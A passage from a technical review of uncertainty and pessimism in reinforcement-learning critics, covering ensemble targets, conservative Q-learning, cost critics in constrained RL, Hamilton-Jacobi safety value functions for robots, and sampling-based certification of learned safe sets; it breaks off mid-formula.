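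Suppose the initial weights give one pair a standard deviation of 10 and another a standard deviation of 1, independently. If raising the first estimate by 1 lowers the second by 0.5, then with shared targets and γ = 0.99, the penalty for the second pair is 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 × 10 = −3.95. This negative penalty acts as a bonus, raising that pair's estimate by almost 4, whereas independent targets would lower it by about 5. Ghasemipour and colleagues found at least one such bonus in 221 of 1,000 simulations with linear critics.

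They then compared the two kinds of target on offline tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze. On two versions of the largest maze, critics with independent targets scored 73 and 71 out of 100 when there were 64 of them, and 47 and 58 when there were four. The best earlier method scored 40 and 48. Shared targets failed completely on the medium and large mazes with either number of critics, although the programs differed in only two lines of code. On easier walking and running tasks, a shared minimum over four critics did about as well as independent targets, but with 64 critics it did much worse on seven of 12 datasets.

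These results don't show that the error bars were the right size. In the mazes, the team subtracted either four or eight standard deviations from the average estimate. If the estimates were unbiased, their errors normally distributed, and the error bars the right size, subtracting four would prevent overestimation in all but about one case in 30,000. The team chose these settings by performance rather than calibration, but their size suggests that the critics' disagreement understated the error.

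Training critics on independent targets can't reveal a mistake that they all make, such as assuming that an untested stretch of floor is like the tested one. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that ensembles sometimes needed an extra penalty when the log contained only expert behavior, because the critics had no examples of poor actions.

### Carrying uncertainty separately from reward

Instead of training many separate critics, one can use less compute by training a single network that produces many versions of its estimate. Each version adds its own fixed random function to the part that the network learns. The network learns to cancel these functions where it has data. Elsewhere the versions still differ, and those differences indicate uncertainty.

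Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, show why ordinary TD learning interferes with this. Rearranging the TD loss shows that the learned part trains as if the reward were

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma g(s',a') - g(s,a)$$

The random function therefore adds noise to every reward, and bootstrapping carries the noise back. Their remedy divides the critic into three networks:

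1. A base network learns the value from the real rewards alone.
2. A corrector learns to cancel g at the states and actions in the data.
3. A third network learns how much uncanceled randomness lies ahead and passes it back through its own targets.

They tested this with a fixed policy on one simulated task, swinging up a pole on a cart. The estimated uncertainty tracked the actual value error more closely than with ordinary TD learning, and the mean value estimates were closer to the observed returns. But they developed the method for exploration, in which a program seeks out uncertain states instead of avoiding them. The version that explored best adds up absolute amounts of randomness, so positive and negative differences no longer cancel, and its output measures how much novelty lies ahead, not the standard deviation of the value.

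### Error bars at longer horizons

Error bars that are accurate for one step may still be too narrow many steps later. Singh (2026) tested this in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* with a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. The simulator has five predictors, and its designers penalize disagreement between them when training a policy. Errors accumulate in the simulator as they do in critics, but it predicts the robot's movements rather than value, so the test is only indirect evidence about critics.

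If errors were normally distributed and the predictors' disagreement matched their standard deviation, 68% of errors would be smaller than the disagreement. In the released simulator, only 16% were smaller after one step. Over forecasts of 100 steps, or two seconds of movement, the share fell to 4.6%.

One cause resembles the problem with shared targets. After each step, the simulator averages the five predictions and gives all five predictors the same average as their next input, so their disagreements can't build up. The predictors also share 89% of their parameters. Singh let each predictor continue from its own forecasts and also trained new ensembles:

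| Ensemble | Errors within one standard deviation over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Correctly sized error bars | 68% |
| Released simulator | 4.6% |
| Released simulator, separate forecasts | 33% |
| Five predictors with shared parameters, separate forecasts, unseen data | 42% |
| Three fully separate predictors, separate forecasts, unseen data | 48% |

Separate forecasts help a lot, but the error bars are still too narrow. No single correction factor can fix the released simulator, because its standard deviation needs to be 6.6 times as large at one step and 31 times as large at 100. A separate factor for each horizon restored its coverage within one standard deviation to the expected 68%, but coverage within two standard deviations reached only 84% at 100 steps, short of the expected 95%. On data that the retrained models hadn't seen, the corrections gave mixed results.

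The disagreement was much better at showing which forecasts were worse, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error over 100 steps. A program could therefore use it to decide where to be careful, but not to calculate how much could go wrong. Singh used ten 20-second recordings of one robot and didn't train a policy, so the test doesn't show how much harm the narrow error bars would cause.

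### What pessimistic methods prove

If a value estimate is a true lower bound, the policy does at least as well on average as the estimate predicts. Most pessimistic methods make low estimates more likely, but there is no proof that those estimates are lower bounds. For a critic that measures harm, the cautious estimate is an upper bound, so the signs below are reversed.

SAC-N extends twin critics to N critics and uses the lowest of their estimates in the target. If ten critics had independent errors that were equally likely to be positive or negative, all ten would be too high only about once in 1,000 cases. But an error of +5 shared by all ten also raises the minimum by 5, so the minimum isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true value.

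SAC-N values each action at the lowest estimate from any of its critics. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) replaces this minimum with the worst case in a set of plausible values. Suppose one critic values two actions at 10 and 0, another values them at 0 and 10, and the policy chooses each action half the time. SAC-N values both actions at 0, and so the policy at 0, even though the policy is worth 5 under either critic's values. The worst case is also 5 if the set contains only the two critics' pairs of values and weighted averages of those pairs.

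Chenreddy and Delage prove that SAC-N is the special case in which the set is a box that covers each action's range separately. With 1,000 recorded moves from a simulated lunar lander, the box scored 69, while an ellipsoid fitted to 90% of the critics' estimates scored 97. With 100,000 moves, the scores were 98 and 104. Chenreddy and Delage don't prove that the estimates are below the true values, and they leave guarantees for finite datasets to future work.

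*Conservative Q-learning.* Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do prove a lower bound. Their method adds two terms to the usual loss. One pushes down the estimates for actions that the learned policy would choose, and the other pushes up the estimates for actions in the log. If π_β is the policy that collected the data and α sets the strength of the penalty, each backup of a table becomes

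$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

An action that the new policy always takes but the log contains only 10% of the time loses 9α. An action that the new policy takes less often than the old one gains value. Averaged over the new policy's actions, the penalty is αD(s), where

$$D(s) = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_\beta(a|s)\big)^2}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

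This is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Pearson χ² divergence. It is zero only when the policies match. With high probability, the estimated value V̂ then satisfies

$$\hat V(s) \le V^\pi(s) - \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k \alpha D(s_k)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k \frac{c}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s_k)}}\Big]$$

where n(s) is the number of times state s appears in the log, and c depends on the size of the rewards and how much outcomes vary. The last term allows for sampling error. If the penalty is at least as large as the sampling term in every state, V̂ is a lower bound on the policy's value. Estimates for individual actions may still be too high. A harsher version without the upward push gives a lower bound for every action in every recorded state.

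The penalty that this guarantee requires can be very large. Suppose c = 1, γ = 0.99 and each state appears 10,000 times in the log. The penalty must then be at least 1 per step, which lowers the value by up to 100. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no return can be above 100, so the bound is not very informative. With a million visits per state, the maximum reduction falls to 10. If the new policy matches the old one exactly in some state, D is zero there, and no finite α meets the condition.

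The proof also assumes that values are stored in a table and that the log contains every action in every recorded state. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear critics and very wide neural networks. In their experiments, they set α by automatic tuning or trial and error, not from the formula. Their method's average estimate was still below the actual return on the three tasks where they checked, while estimates that used the minimum of several critics tended to be too high.

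Conservative Q-learning did especially well on logs that mixed good and bad behavior. On a mixture of random and expert data for the Walker2d robot, it scored 91, while none of the other methods scored above 3. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method's performance falls as the share of random data grows. One possible reason is that the formula penalizes an action more when it is rarer in the data. Suppose an expert always takes one of ten actions and a random policy picks among all ten equally. If half the data come from the expert, the penalty for copying the expert is 0.8α per step. If only a tenth does, the penalty is 4.3α, even though the expert's action is just as good.

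*Conformal scaling.* Conformal prediction uses data held back from training to set an error limit that new examples will rarely exceed. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, applies it to an offline method called implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values only from recorded actions. UNIQ proceeds in three steps:

1. It calculates the absolute TD error for each held-out move and finds the limit that about 90% of them stay below.
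2. It divides the ensemble's disagreement in each state by this limit.
3. It uses lower value estimates in states where the result is high.

If new moves come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, conformal prediction guarantees that at least 90% of their TD errors will be below the limit. This guarantee doesn't cover the value error, which could be 100 times the limit at γ = 0.99 even if every TD error were below the limit and outcomes involved no chance. TD errors above the limit could also be arbitrarily large, and a new policy may visit states that are rare in the log.

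### Penalties accumulate too

Subtracting a penalty of b from every target lowers the final value by b/(1−γ), just as a constant error of −b would. At γ = 0.99, subtracting one local standard deviation σ at every backup lowers the estimate by 100σ. If the errors are independent, their total has a standard deviation of only 7.1σ, so the penalty is 14 times that. The same penalty would exactly cancel a constant bias of +σ. Subtracting eight times the 7.1σ once at the end would lower the estimate by only 57σ.

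O'Donoghue and colleagues show the same effect in exploration, where the adjustment is a bonus. In their example, one action earns a single uncertain reward, and another leads to a chain of H smaller ones. The total uncertainty is the same for both, but adding standard deviations along the chain makes the second action look √H times as uncertain. In an experiment with a chain of ten rewards, a program that added standard deviations took much longer to find the better action than one that added variances.

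A penalty at every step also favors short routes. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 for each step through poorly covered states. Without discounting, a 20-step route worth 15 and a two-step route worth 6 then both have a penalized value of 5. This caution is useful if the long route is unreliable, but otherwise taking the short route gives up most of the available reward.

Upadhyay's tests show how sensitive results can be to the size of the penalty. UNIQ subtracts κ standard deviations from each target. On one dataset for the simulated Hopper robot, its score fell from 58.1 with κ = 0 to 47.5 with κ = 0.5 and 13.7 with κ = 1. At κ = 1, UNIQ scored slightly worse with conformal scaling (13.7) than without it (16.1). Upadhyay argues that the scaling is essential because removing it reduced the score from 59.3 to 16.1, but that comparison also changed κ from 0 to 1. These figures come from single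 training runs. With κ chosen separately for each task, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over nine tasks, compared with 81.6 for IQL.

### The case against a penalty

A program that avoids everything unfamiliar can't discover that an unfamiliar action is better. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines. The logged data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, a program always plays the first machine, however good the second one is.

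Their alternative averages over plausible environments instead of assuming a bad one, and trains a policy whose actions depend on what has happened so far. Such a policy can briefly try the second machine and then choose. Suppose it gets 100 plays and uses ten as a test. It wins about 90 times instead of 50 if the second machine pays out 90% of the time, and about 46 times if that machine pays out only 10% of the time. This argument depends on mistakes doing little damage. If a single try could wreck the robot, the program would have no chance to use what it learned.

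For larger tasks, Ni and colleagues developed NEUBAY, which trains a policy inside an ensemble of 100 learned simulators. Without the penalty, value estimates would normally inflate, so NEUBAY relies on long simulated runs, often of 64 to 512 steps. At γ = 0.99, a value estimate 256 steps ahead is discounted to 8%, so inflating it adds little error. Simulated runs stop when the simulators' predictions differ more than they ever do on the recorded data. NEUBAY therefore still depends on an uncertainty estimate, but only to tell familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, the use that Singh's results support best.

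Ni and colleagues then added an uncertainty penalty to their own method. The table gives average scores:

| Penalty strength | D4RL walking and running | NeoRL walking and running | Robot hand | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties lowered the average in every group, but this comparison favors the version without a penalty, because the team had tuned the other settings for that version. There were also large gains on some datasets that the averages don't show. On one Hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106.

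NEUBAY had the best average score of any method compared on seven of 33 datasets. It was among the best on five of the 11 low-quality datasets and five of the seven medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only three of the 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. It averaged 28.8 across the six maze datasets, while the best pessimistic method that also used a learned simulator averaged 64.9.

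These results suggest that pessimism helps most when the log contains good behavior but little else, and hurts most when the log contains mainly poor behavior. The right amount is hard to choose from the log alone. Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for each dataset by running the trained policies in the real test environment. This is common in benchmark studies but impossible for a system that must be safe the first time it runs.

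## What happens when the value being estimated measures danger?

When a critic predicts harm instead of reward, the dangerous mistake is an estimate that is too low. The usual setting for such critics is *constrained reinforcement learning*. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, such as 1 for every step inside a hazard zone, and a *cost critic* estimates the total cost ahead. The program looks for the policy that solves

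$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. Many algorithms turn the limit into a penalty. They maximize J_R − m(J_C − d), raising the multiplier m while the cost is over the limit and lowering it otherwise.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that the limit applies only to the average. If a crash counts as 100 and the limit is 25, a policy that crashes in one run out of four satisfies the constraint.

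### Why dangerous actions look safe

While the cost is over the limit, the program favors actions with low estimated costs, so maximization bias works in reverse and makes costs look too low.

The search for reward makes the problem worse because it pushes the policy toward anything that appears to meet the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, ten high-reward policies each have a true cost of 27, and each cost estimate has an independent error distributed uniformly between -4 and 4. Each policy then has a one-in-four chance of appearing to meet the limit. The chance that at least one appears to meet it is 94%, although all ten exceed it.

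Backups then carry the low estimates to earlier states. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that soft actor-critic severely underestimates cost and frequently violates the limit when it learns under a cost limit. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in two standard algorithms that learn only from the current policy's data: constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier m much as a thermostat adjusts heating. Throughout training, the critic's estimates for various states were well below the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy.

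The comparison shows that the bias exists, but not what causes it. The critics in these algorithms evaluate the current policy, so their targets contain no explicit minimum over actions. Gao and colleagues argue that the policy update has a similar effect to taking that minimum. In their appendix, they also suggest a simpler reason. A critic with random initial weights will probably underestimate the cost wherever the true cost is high, until training corrects it.

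### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, adds an artificial cost near places where the agent has recently been in danger:

1. A memory stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost.
2. For each new state, the program finds the ten most similar states in memory and computes an extra cost c_I, which is larger the closer they are.
3. The critic's target becomes the real cost plus βc_I plus the discounted estimate for the next state.
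4. The program raises the weight β if the critic's estimate is below the true value, and lowers it if the estimate is above.

The rule for the fourth step is

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\Big\{\gamma^n\Big(\beta - \frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon}{c_I}\Big),\ 0\Big\}$$

where n counts the updates, α is the step size and ε is the critic's value error.

The team tested MICE on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. In four, a small robot or car had to reach goals or drive in circles without entering forbidden areas. In the other four, a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each method trained for ten million steps, with six runs per task. MICE violated the cost limit much less often than the standard methods on the navigation tasks, and its average cost stayed under the limit throughout training on the running tasks. Its rewards were similar to or better than those of the other methods,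 and the bias in its cost estimates approached zero.

That last result is partly built in, because the rule for β requires the true value, which the critic is supposed to learn. Gao and colleagues approximate it by adding up discounted costs along sampled runs. But if those sums are accurate enough to correct the critic, they could also train it directly, and the paper doesn't compare the two options. The sums are also least reliable when serious costs are rare, since most runs then contain none.

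The memory can only flag dangers the agent has already met. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that collecting unsafe examples is too expensive in areas such as driving, and suggest filling the memory from existing data instead.

Their theoretical guarantees are weak too. The proof that the critic converges to the true values assumes a table and unlimited visits to every state and action, and it works because the factor γⁿ makes the added cost fade away. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.00004 after 1,000. The proof therefore shows that the correction does no lasting harm, not that it removes the bias while the agent is learning. A second theorem limits the cost after one policy update to

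$$d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where I is the total added cost, φ limits the size of the policy update, and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With the paper's settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1,400ε. An ε of only 0.1 would allow the cost to exceed the limit of 25 by up to 140, minus the added cost.

Adding a fixed cost did not work as well as the memory-based cost. When Gao and colleagues tried fixed amounts of 3, 5 and 15 instead, rewards fell, and 5 led to more violations than 3. A fixed amount makes every state look worse without showing the policy which states are dangerous. The comparison covers only three amounts, so chance differences between training runs may explain why violations were higher at 5 than at 3.

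Other remedies raise the estimates only where they are uncertain. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses an upper confidence bound from an ensemble of cost critics. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) does the same for offline data, and notes that this rules out some acceptable policies. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the cost of actions that are unsafe or missing from the log. Gao and colleagues also tried the reverse of TD3, taking the higher of two cost critics' estimates. This reduced but didn't remove the underestimation on two navigation tasks.

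### The worst moment instead of the total

Some failures should never happen, however low the average cost. For these, engineers use a *safety value function*, which predicts the worst moment ahead instead of a total. Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative numbers meaning failure. The safety value is the worst margin the system will meet if it acts as safely as it can:

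$$V(s) = \max_\pi\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ g(s_t)$$

Suppose a cart rolls toward a wall at three cells per step. Each time it brakes, its speed falls by one before it moves. If it starts braking five cells away, it moves two cells, then one, and stops with two cells to spare, so its safety value is 2. If it starts two cells away, it needs three cells to stop and has only two, so its safety value is −1. Its current margin there is 2, but the crash is already unavoidable. If a learned critic gave this state a positive value, the state would be a *false-safe state*.

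Without chance, the safety value satisfies its own Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \min\big\{\,g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\,\big\}$$

The worst moment is either now or later, so the backup takes the smaller of the current margin and the best value available in the next state.

Errors pass through this backup differently than through a sum. If the robot is closer to an obstacle now than it will be later, the minimum selects the current margin, and an overestimate of the future has no effect. But if the danger lies ahead, the minimum selects the next state's value, including its full error. One-step errors then add up until the worst moment, as they do for undiscounted rewards. Suppose a crash 100 steps ahead has a margin of −0.5, and each estimate on the way is 0.01 higher than its target. The estimate 100 steps before the crash is then +0.5, so a state that leads to a crash looks safe.

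A backup without discounting never increases the largest error but might not shrink it, so repeated backups may not converge to the true values. The equation also has more than one solution. For example, a critic that gives every state the worst margin found anywhere satisfies it exactly. A critic that satisfies the equation at every state can underestimate the true values like this, but it can't overestimate them. Its value never exceeds the current margin and never falls as the robot takes the highest-valued actions, so the robot never meets a margin below the predicted one.

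### How discounting changes the safe set

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version that many later methods use:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma\,\min\big\{\,g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\,\big\}$$

This backup multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so it has a single solution and repeated backups converge to it. But that solution is a different quantity, computed as if the task had a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step, so distant failures matter less.

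Suppose a robot has a margin of 1 at every step until an unavoidable failure k steps ahead, when the margin drops to −1 and stays there. The true safety value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ, which is positive if the failure is far enough away. The table shows when this happens and how large the value error can be if no one-step residual exceeds 0.01.

| Discount factor | The doomed state looks safe from | Limit on the value error |
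|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps before failure | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 10 |

A higher discount factor γ lets the robot detect failures sooner but allows more error to accumulate. At γ = 0.99, the limit on the error is as large as the robot's margin. Detection also depends on the size of the margin. If the margin were 10 before the failure instead of 1, a state only 10 steps from the failure would look safe at γ = 0.99. Rao and colleagues therefore treat the states with nonnegative values as the safe set only as γ approaches 1.

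Another option is to discount the future without changing its sign. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, derive such a recursion in continuous time for reaching a target, and note that the same argument works for avoiding failure. In discrete steps, the avoidance version becomes

$$V(s) = \min\big\{\,g(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(s')\,\big\}$$

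The doomed robot's value is now −γᵏ, which is negative however distant the failure is. But with γ = 0.99, the value is only −0.01 when failure is 458 steps away, so an error of 0.01 in the critic can hide any failure further away than that. Over an unlimited horizon, every state from which the robot can stay safe forever has a value of zero, so the value no longer shows how large the margin is.

In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) note that a strict division into safe and unsafe states is no longer useful when a policy acts randomly, because such a policy has some chance of failure from most states. One remedy is to replace the margin with a record of whether a failure has occurred, so that the value becomes the probability of failure.

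### An exact fit on the unsafe side

Robots move continuously, and engineers often write the safety equation in continuous time. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, prove that a critic can then satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still be too optimistic. Let W(x, τ) be the critic's estimate of the worst margin over the next τ seconds from state x. Its *drift* is the rate at which the estimate changes as the robot moves under the best control u:

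$$\rho_W = \max_u \nabla_x W \cdot f(x,u) - \frac{\partial W}{\partial \tau}$$

Here f gives the robot's motion. The equation is

$$\min\{\,g(x) - W,\ \rho_W\,\} = 0, \qquad W(x,0) = g(x)$$

At each point, the estimate equals the current margin if the worst moment is now, and stays constant along the best path if the worst moment is still ahead.

Jang and Xiao show that if a critic without jumps satisfies this equation almost everywhere, its estimate is never below the true value. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions on a set with no volume, such as a line across a surface. The critic may have a kink there, where its slope is undefined and the equation can't be checked.

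A falling drone shows how this can go wrong. Suppose its motors can no longer hold it up, so it falls at 1 meter per second, although it can still move sideways at up to 1 meter per second. Its margin is its height z, and x is its sideways position. Steering can't slow the fall, so the true value is z − τ. But the formula

$$W = z - \min(|x|,\ \tau)$$

also satisfies the equation, except at its kinks. From a height of 3 meters with 5 seconds left, the true value is −2, a certain crash. At x = 2, the formula gives +1. It treats the line x = 0 as a refuge that the drone loses 2 meters of height to reach, after which it loses no more. That is false, but only on the line itself, and randomly chosen training points almost never land exactly on a line.

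The theorem assumes that the motion is known and free of outside disturbances, and that the network achieves a fit no real network does. Most networks are also smooth, so they would round off the kink at x = 0. The drift would then be close to −1 in a narrow strip around that line, and this could show up in training if a training point landed there.

Outside safety problems, the ordinary Bellman equation can also have many solutions when states are continuous, as *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves. For a linear system with $n$ state variables, it has at least $\binom{2n}{n}$ solutions, which is 184,756 for ten variables.

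### Training that penalizes only optimism

Jang and Xiao replace the equation with two inequalities. The estimate must never exceed the current margin, and its drift must never be negative in a state that the critic marks as safe. If a smooth critic satisfies both everywhere, the estimate can't fall while the robot follows the critic's best action, and the margin stays at least as large as the estimate. Every state marked as safe is then truly safe, although the critic may fail to mark some safe states as safe.

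Their training method works as follows:

1. The network's output is a smoothed version of the current margin minus a nonnegative amount, which enforces the first inequality apart from a small smoothing error.
2. The loss rewards higher estimates, so that the critic marks as many states as possible as safe.
3. A penalty applies wherever the drift falls below 0.02. A drift above that has no penalty.
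4. The program searches for the arrangements of obstacles that violate the second inequality most, and trains on them again.

Training uses the ordinary equation for the first half to bring the estimates close to the right values, then switches to the one-sided loss.

The search matters because checking the inequalities at random points could miss the drone's false refuge as easily as checking the equation could. Jang and Xiao prove that the negative drift along the robot's path adds up to at least the size of the overestimate. In the drone example, the overestimate is 3, and the drone spends its last 3 seconds on the line, where the value falls by 1 per second. A squared loss on the ordinary equation also penalizes this strip, but no more than equally large errors on the cautious side.

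The main test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. A grid solver computed nearly exact safety values. The table compares the method with six others, and with a version of the same model trained only on the ordinary equation, on five groups of obstacle layouts. The last two columns give the rate for the worst group. The collisions come from simulated runs that started in states marked as safe.

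| Method | Safe states found (%) | False-safe states (%) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HJRNO | 99.2 | 2.2 | 6.85 |
| ORN-CBF | 99.7 | 0.12 | 1.32 |
| OCR | 99.7 | 0.056 | 0.71 |
| Combining single-obstacle values | 99.2 | 0.0049 | 0.45 |
| PCR+ExactBC | 98.2 | 0.0011 | 0.22 |
| certFNO | 78.2 | 0.0001 | 0.14 |
| Same model, ordinary equation only | 99.3 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| One-sided training | 99.1 | 0 | 0 |

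One-sided training removed the observed false-safe states while losing only 0.2 percentage points of the safe set. The comparison with the ordinary equation is slightly unfair, because its 0.04% rate includes states within the grid solver's margin of error, which the other methods' rates exclude. Low collision rates don't clearly indicate a bad fit, since even the grid solver's values led to collisions in 0.09% of runs. Those collisions happened because a robot at the very edge of the safe set has no room for small timing errors.

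The method can still fail. It reads at most six obstacles near the car and merges any extra ones into larger disks. Because of this merging, it found as few as 86% of the safe states in crowded layouts. In one scene, it labeled 784 unsafe grid points as safe. All of them involved merged obstacles larger than any in training, and a check on the critic's inputs would have flagged them. The car also collided in two of 48,000 runs from states that really were safe, so the fault in those two runs was in the steering rather than the safe set.

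Jang and Xiao also tested the one-sided method on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, too many for a grid solver. Collision rates were 0.004% among sparse obstacles, 0.16% among dense ones and 0.025% in a large room, compared with 0.10%, 0.29% and 13.2% for DeepReach, which trains a separate network on the ordinary equation for each scene. Among dense obstacles, however, the one-sided method found only 79% of the states known to be safe.

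Every safety value in these tests covered only one second of motion, so the experiments don't show how the errors would grow over a long task. Jang and Xiao also make no formal guarantee for the trained network. The drift was still negative in about 0.08% of two million test configurations. A system that relied on this critic would need a separate check or a statistical correction, such as a conformal one.

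### Looking many steps ahead

One-step safety backups are also slow, since news of a failure moves back only one step at a time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, adapt the λ-return to safety values. With signs reversed so that positive still means safe, their method works like this:

1. It draws a random number of steps n, with an average of 1/(1−λ).
2. It finds the lowest margin recorded over the next n steps.
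3. With probability δⁿ, it also looks up the critic's estimate for the state after those steps. Otherwise it ignores everything beyond them.
4. The target is the lowest of these numbers.

With λ = δ = 0.99 and no upper limit on n, each backup multiplies the largest error by at most 0.50, compared with 0.99 for the one-step discounted version. If no residual exceeds 0.01, the value error is at most 0.02 instead of 1. However, this limit applies to the distance from the method's own solution, not from the true safety value. Chen and colleagues' proof implies that this solution never overstates the danger, but it can understate it because the method sometimes ignores the later future. In the example of the doomed robot, the method detects the failure earlier than discounting at 0.99 does, but the state still looks safe when failure is 167 or more steps away, compared with 69 or more for discounting.

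Chen and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with a fixed walking policy. The critic had to predict whether the robot would lose its balance or, in some tests, be hit by a thrown ball. For states that led to a violation, the table gives the percentage that each critic marked as safe. These states are unsafe under that walking policy, though a better policy might have recovered from them.

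| Test | One-step discounted | λ = 0.99 | Trained on complete outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.7 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 60.5 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Real robot, pushes | 45.2 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72.2 | 30.5 | 23.2 |

The difference in simulation is very large, but slow learning probably explains much of it. Every critic started with values that marked all states as strongly safe. The target network moved 5% toward the critic every ten updates, so each backup lagged by about 200 updates, and training lasted only 2,000 updates. The one-step critic therefore had time for about ten full backups, and many of its misses may be states whose initial safe values had not yet been corrected.

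On the real robot, the new method used extra loss terms in training that the one-step baseline lacked, including one for getting the sign of the value right. A fairer comparison is with the same method at λ = 0, which keeps these terms but uses one-step targets. With λ = 0, the method missed 54.0% of the dangerous states with thrown balls and 31.8% with pushes, so longer targets still helped. In the push test, λ = 0.5 missed 18.8%, slightly fewer than λ = 0.99, perhaps because noisy sensors make distant events harder to predict.

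Chen and colleagues train two critics and use the lower of their danger estimates in the target, as TD3 does for rewards. This keeps false alarms from spreading backward but can understate the danger.

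## Can a learned safety value be corrected well enough to carry a guarantee?

The worst-case bounds in earlier sections start from the residual at each backup and add up its possible effects. Engineers who have a simulator can instead start the system in a state that the critic marks as safe, run it, and see whether it fails. The gap between the estimate and the outcome then includes every error along the chain of backups. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) uses many such runs to shrink the set of states that a critic marks as safe.

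### Shrinking the safe set

Let V̂(x) be the learned safety value of state x. Let J(x) be the worst margin the system actually meets when it starts in x and follows the learned safety controller. The correction δ is the highest learned value of any state whose run fails:

$$\delta = \max_x\big\{\hat V(x) : J(x) \le 0\big\}$$

The corrected safe set contains only the states with V̂(x) > δ. The learned controller avoids failure from all of them, so the best possible controller does too.

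Suppose five runs start from states with learned values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the runs from 0.4 and 0.1 end in a crash. Then δ is 0.4, and only the states at 0.9 and 0.6 remain. The state at 0.2 drops out even though its run was safe.

Finding δ exactly would take a run from every state, so Lin and Bansal estimate it from samples:

1. The program draws N states at random from those with learned values above the current δ. At the start, it draws from all states.
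2. It simulates a run of the learned controller from each.
3. If any run fails, it raises δ to the highest learned value among the failed starts and draws a new batch.
4. It stops when a whole batch finishes without a failure.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose that more than a fraction ε of the states in the corrected set were unsafe. A run from a random state would then succeed with a probability below 1 − ε, and N runs in a row would all succeed with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. To keep the chance of such luck at or below β, the program needs

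$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With ε = 0.001 and β at one in a million, N is 13,809, so that many clean runs give near-certainty that at most 0.1% of the states in the set are unsafe. N is the same for three state variables as for 40. Making β ten times smaller adds only about 2,300 runs, but making ε ten times smaller multiplies N by about ten.

Lin and Bansal used a looser formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), and set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which requires 75,683 runs. If 0.1% of the set were unsafe, a batch of that size would contain about 76 failures, so a batch with no failures usually means the true share is much lower. They tested each corrected set with a million new starts, and between 3 and 32 runs failed per set. Drawing new batches until one passes gives a bad set several chances to pass. With four batches, the risk of a false certificate could be four times β, which is still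 negligible.

A single unlucky state can still determine δ. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. If k of the N runs fail, the guarantee holds for any ε and β that satisfy

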